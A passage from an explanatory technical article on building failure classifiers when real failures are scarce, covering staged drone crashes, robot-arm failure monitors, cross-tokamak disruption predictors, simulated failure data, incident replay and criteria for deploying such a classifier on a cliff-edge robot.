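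Substitute data usually break the assumption in a similar way. A simulator produces failures in whatever proportions its designers chose, near misses overrepresent dangers that someone noticed in time, and language models mostly generate the most obvious accidents. Engineers can check the assumption for successes by comparing the classifier's scores on synthetic successes with its scores on real safe decisions from the silent run. If 1% of the synthetic successes score above 0.9 and 8% of the real ones do, the corrected probabilities are wrong. Checking the assumption for failures requires real failures.

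### Crashing a cheap drone on purpose

Some systems can fail for real at little cost. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) fitted a hobby drone with a protective hull and let it fly into things 11,500 times, over 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments. The hulls were cheap and easy to replace.

The drone took off and flew straight in a random direction until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and repeated this in another direction, until it could not recover from a collision. An accelerometer registered the moment of impact, so nobody had to label the recordings by hand. The program marked the first part of each flight as safe and the last part as dangerous, and discarded the images in between. After this first round, the drone flew using the policy it had learned, which produced harder examples because it crashed only where the policy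 failed.

The researchers considered steering the drone into obstacles by hand but rejected the idea because human intuition would bias the choice of crashes. The same bias applies to any staged failure. If the cliff robot's engineers choose how each fall begins, their tests will cover the falls they already had in mind, so they should pick the speed, angle and starting point at random.

The trained network predicts from the camera image whether it is safe to fly straight ahead. It also scores the left and right parts of the image, and these scores determine which way the drone turns. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, over five flights in each environment. The comparison method estimated the distance to obstacles from the camera image, and the human pilots saw only that image.

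| Environment | Distance estimates | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3 m | 28 m | 84 m |
| Office floor (seen in training) | 14 m | 54 m | 100 m |
| Entrance hall (seen in training) | 13 m | 42 m | 120 m |
| Hallway | 25 m | 115 m | 96 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 26 m | 87 m | 69 m |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 12 m | 22 m | 71 m |

The glass door result is the most relevant here because Sadeghi and Levine's simulator-trained drone flew into a glass door. Gandhi and colleagues did not have to anticipate glass because their drone had already crashed into it.

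The drone still collided every 22 to 115 metres, so the method would not make a heavy delivery drone safe. Training and testing also used the same model of drone. A team that crashed a cheap drone to protect an expensive one would need to check that a classifier trained on the cheap drone works on the expensive one.

Staged failures are useful for testing even when there are too few for training. If a classifier catches all 20 staged falls, the 95% confidence limit on its true miss rate is still as high as 14%, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. To support a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence, it has to catch 59 out of 59, and for a rate below 1%, 299 out of 299. These limits apply only to falls like the staged ones.

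### Monitors trained on a handful of real failures

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained a failure monitor on two dozen real failures of a robot arm. The monitor reads the internal activity of the robot's policy, broken down into features that each track something recognizable, such as the gripper being about to close. A simple statistical model learns how those features behave when a run is failing.

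In one task, the arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 11 of 19 attempts failed. In the other, it had to stack cups, and 14 of 22 failed. The researchers scored each attempt with a monitor trained on all the others. The AUROC was 0.70 for the stove task (95% interval 0.44 to 0.95) and 0.60 for the cups (0.33 to 0.86), so neither result is clearly better than chance.

The researchers tested whether the small number of failures explained this and concluded that it did not. They trained monitors on random sets of simulated episodes with the same numbers of failures and successes as the real-robot data, and the median AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00. They also retrained the real-robot monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts and found no improvement as the number grew.

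They blame the recordings instead. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the images in those attempts came after the failure had begun. The simulated failures ran to the time limit, and 64% to 66% of their images came after that point.

This explanation is plausible, but the simulated episodes also involved different tasks and a different policy. Retraining on simulated recordings cut off after two seconds would test the explanation directly. Longer recordings would also help a catastrophe classifier less than these figures suggest. In simulation, the monitors typically raised the alarm 17 to 28 steps after the failure had started, so part of their high score came from recognizing failures already under way. The images from before the failure matter more for a classifier that has to act beforehand. Engineers who stage a harmless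 failure should record from well before it begins until it ends, so that the recording can help a classifier both anticipate failures and recognize them.

Ahmed and colleagues had also specified several other monitor designs in advance. The best of these reached 0.84 on the stove and 0.70 on the cups. These scores are somewhat flattering because they chose the best design from the results. On the cups, it caught all six attempts that failed at the second cup but none of the four that failed at the first, which had stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognize. A reader given only the overall figure of 8 failures caught out of 14 would not know that the monitor missed every failure of one type.

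### Borrowing failures from other machines

Fusion researchers have worked on this problem for years, with real failures to study and a deadline to meet. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines extremely hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly escapes control and its electric current collapses within a fraction of a second, which puts enormous forces on the structure. Operators of existing tokamaks often accept disruptions while exploring the machines' limits. At ITER, a much larger international machine under construction, no more than 1% of full-power runs may end in a disruption, and there is no operating data yet.

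Fusion researchers train disruption predictors on existing machines and test them on others. One of the earliest attempts reached 90% accuracy on the machine that supplied its training data but never exceeded 70% on another, according to *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression* (2023).

In a 2019 *Nature* paper, *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang trained a neural network only on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in California. The network could predict disruptions on the larger Joint European Torus in Britain. Transfer from a smaller machine to a larger one is the kind that matters for ITER. Adding a small amount of data from the British machine to the training set raised predictive performance above 90%, according to the Krell Institute's *Alumnus's Code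 Could be Key to Fusion Energy*.

Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, investigated which training data must come from a new machine itself. They used data from three tokamaks, DIII-D, Alcator C-Mod and EAST. When trained on EAST's full training set, their network predicted EAST's disruptions with an AUROC of 0.973. When trained on only 20 EAST disruptions, along with thousands of normal EAST runs and more than a thousand runs from the other two machines, it reached 0.959.

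They conclude from this and similar experiments that normal operation is specific to each machine, while disruptions have much in common across machines. This is convenient because a new machine can safely provide normal runs, and the disruption data can come from other machines. The cliff robot's engineers could likewise record their own robot's safe driving and use data on falls from an older model of the robot.

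If most of the failures in such a mixture come from one machine and most of the normal runs from another, the classifier may learn to tell the machines apart. The mixture therefore needs a version of the earlier check on synthetic successes, to confirm that the classifier also passes normal runs from the old machine. Zhu and colleagues rescaled each signal by its own machine's average and spread, which removes some of the differences that could identify a machine.

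They also had to adapt the labels to each machine, because events unfold at different speeds. They counted the last 75 milliseconds before a disruption as dangerous on C-Mod, 400 on DIII-D and 500 on EAST. They measured performance 50 milliseconds before the disruption, the minimum warning they expect future machines to need to limit the damage. On C-Mod the AUROC was only 0.801, even with that machine's own data. Many of its disruptions come from metal impurities that cool the plasma within a few tens of milliseconds, and the signals beforehand resemble normal operation.

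Other projects have tried to use even less data from the target machine. *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022) describes moving a predictor from J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak, to EAST with just 20 EAST runs. *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) describes combining existing machines' high-performance runs with the new machine's low-performance runs to predict disruptions in the new machine's high-performance runs. If failures at low power do little damage, operators can collect the new machine's first failure data from low-power runs.

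### Replacing the target machine's failures with simulated ones

The problem is hardest when the predictor has to be trained without any real data from the new machine. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, trained a predictor on EAST and tested it on 1,596 runs of J-TEXT, 296 of which ended in disruption. In place of real J-TEXT data, they simulated the machine's plasma with a physics program and calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have recorded.

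The simulated signals were too clean and differed visibly from real ones when the researchers mapped the network's internal representations. The researchers therefore split each simulated signal into frequencies, kept the timing of each frequency, and replaced its strength with the average from real EAST disruptions. The table shows the results on J-TEXT. Pretraining means the network first learned from 18 million unlabelled stretches of EAST data. The last column averages the share of disruptions caught and the share of normal runs cleared.

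| Training | Disruptions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST only, from scratch | 99% | 91% | 26% | 54% |
| EAST with pretraining | 79% | 56% | 50% | 62% |
| Plus simulated J-TEXT signals | 92% | 73% | 39% | 60% |
| Plus adapted J-TEXT signals | 69% | 45% | 57% | 62% |

Liu and colleagues' method barely changed balanced accuracy, which went from about 61.5% to 62%. They present the rise in accuracy from 50% to 57% as the method's benefit, but that rise came mostly from the predictor raising the alarm less often. Four in five of these runs are normal, so a predictor that never raised the alarm would be 81% accurate. With the method, the predictor misses 31% of disruptions, up from 21%.

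The same network was 91% accurate on EAST itself. Comparing this with Zhu and colleagues' results suggests that a few real failures from the target machine, together with its normal runs, are far more useful for training than simulated failures. The projects used different networks, machines and measures, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Liu and colleagues had a modest number of simulations because each one takes a lot of computation, and more might help.

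A predictor that works on every existing tokamak could still fail on ITER, where fusion reactions will heat the plasma and may cause kinds of disruption that no earlier machine has recorded. Training on all but one machine and testing on the one left out is a good way to check how a predictor will do on a new machine, but it can't show whether the predictor would catch disruptions with a new cause.

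### Replaying an incident

When a real failure occurs, the engineers should first run its recording through the classifier and note when the score crosses the threshold. An alarm that comes too late to prevent the failure counts as a miss. The replay is valid only up to the first alarm, since the robot would have acted differently after it.

They can then rebuild the incident in the simulator. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) does this to find out why a robot's action did not have the effect its model predicted. It reconstructs the scene from the robot's cameras and repeats the action in simulation. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was adequate and the model had not learned this situation. If the action failed in reality but works in the simulator, the simulator is wrong, and more data from it would repeat the error.

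In the first case, the program generates 20 variations of the scene, choosing actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain, and retrains the model on them. On a simulated task of organizing a tabletop, success rose from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 general examples to the original 40,000 raised it only to 16%. The model plans tasks and doesn't block dangers, but the comparison is encouraging for a team that has one incident to learn from. Adding noise to the robot's view of the scene made the reconstruction less accurate, so the method worked less well.

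If only one or two incidents are on record, engineers may not be able to reserve any just for testing. In that case, they should replay each one through the classifier before training on any of them, and write down the result.

### Combining the sources and deciding whether to deploy

For the cliff robot, a reasonable training set would take normal driving from the real robot and each type of fall from the cheapest source. The simulator could supply falls at high speed, and a cheap copy driven off a low step could supply real ones. Near misses could show how the robot behaves close to the edge. Each source should provide successes as well as failures, so that the classifier can't use the source to predict failure. Before training anything, the engineers should set aside some of the staged falls for testing.

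It is less clear whether to mix real and simulated data throughout training. Grislain and colleagues got their best result by using only real data in the last stage, while the Guardian failure detector did best on real images when trained on both together. Guardian had no separate stage of training on simulated data, which may explain the difference. The safest course is to train both ways and compare the two versions on real recordings held out from both training sets.

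A classifier should not be deployed if it misses a real incident or raises an alarm too late to act on. The same applies if it misses almost every case of one type of failure, even if its average is good, or if it can't beat a trivial rule or a general model that wasn't trained for the task on real recordings. Frequent false alarms are also disqualifying if a person has to review them, because someone who dismisses a hundred alarms a day will eventually dismiss a real one.

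Whether the engineers can rely on the classifier alone depends on how much risk the operators accept. Suppose the robot would fall once in 100,000 decisions without a classifier, and its operators accept one fall in ten million. The classifier may then miss at most 1% of falls. To support that claim, the engineers would have to stage 299 falls and the classifier would have to catch them all. If they can stage only 20, catching them all would only support a claim that the robot falls at most once in about 700,000 decisions. They would then need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a railing or a rule that keeps the robot two metres from the edge. They also need such a safeguard for any type of fall that they can neither stage nor simulate convincingly.

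A classifier that passes these tests can still become unreliable when the system changes. Most disruption predictors assume that the system in use is identical to the one that supplied the training data, but *A control oriented strategy of disruption prediction to avoid the configuration collapse* (2024) describes how fusion experiments systematically violate this assumption as they evolve. New tyres, a new camera or an updated policy would also violate it for the cliff robot. After each change, the engineers should repeat the silent run and at least some of the staged falls before relying on the old threshold.
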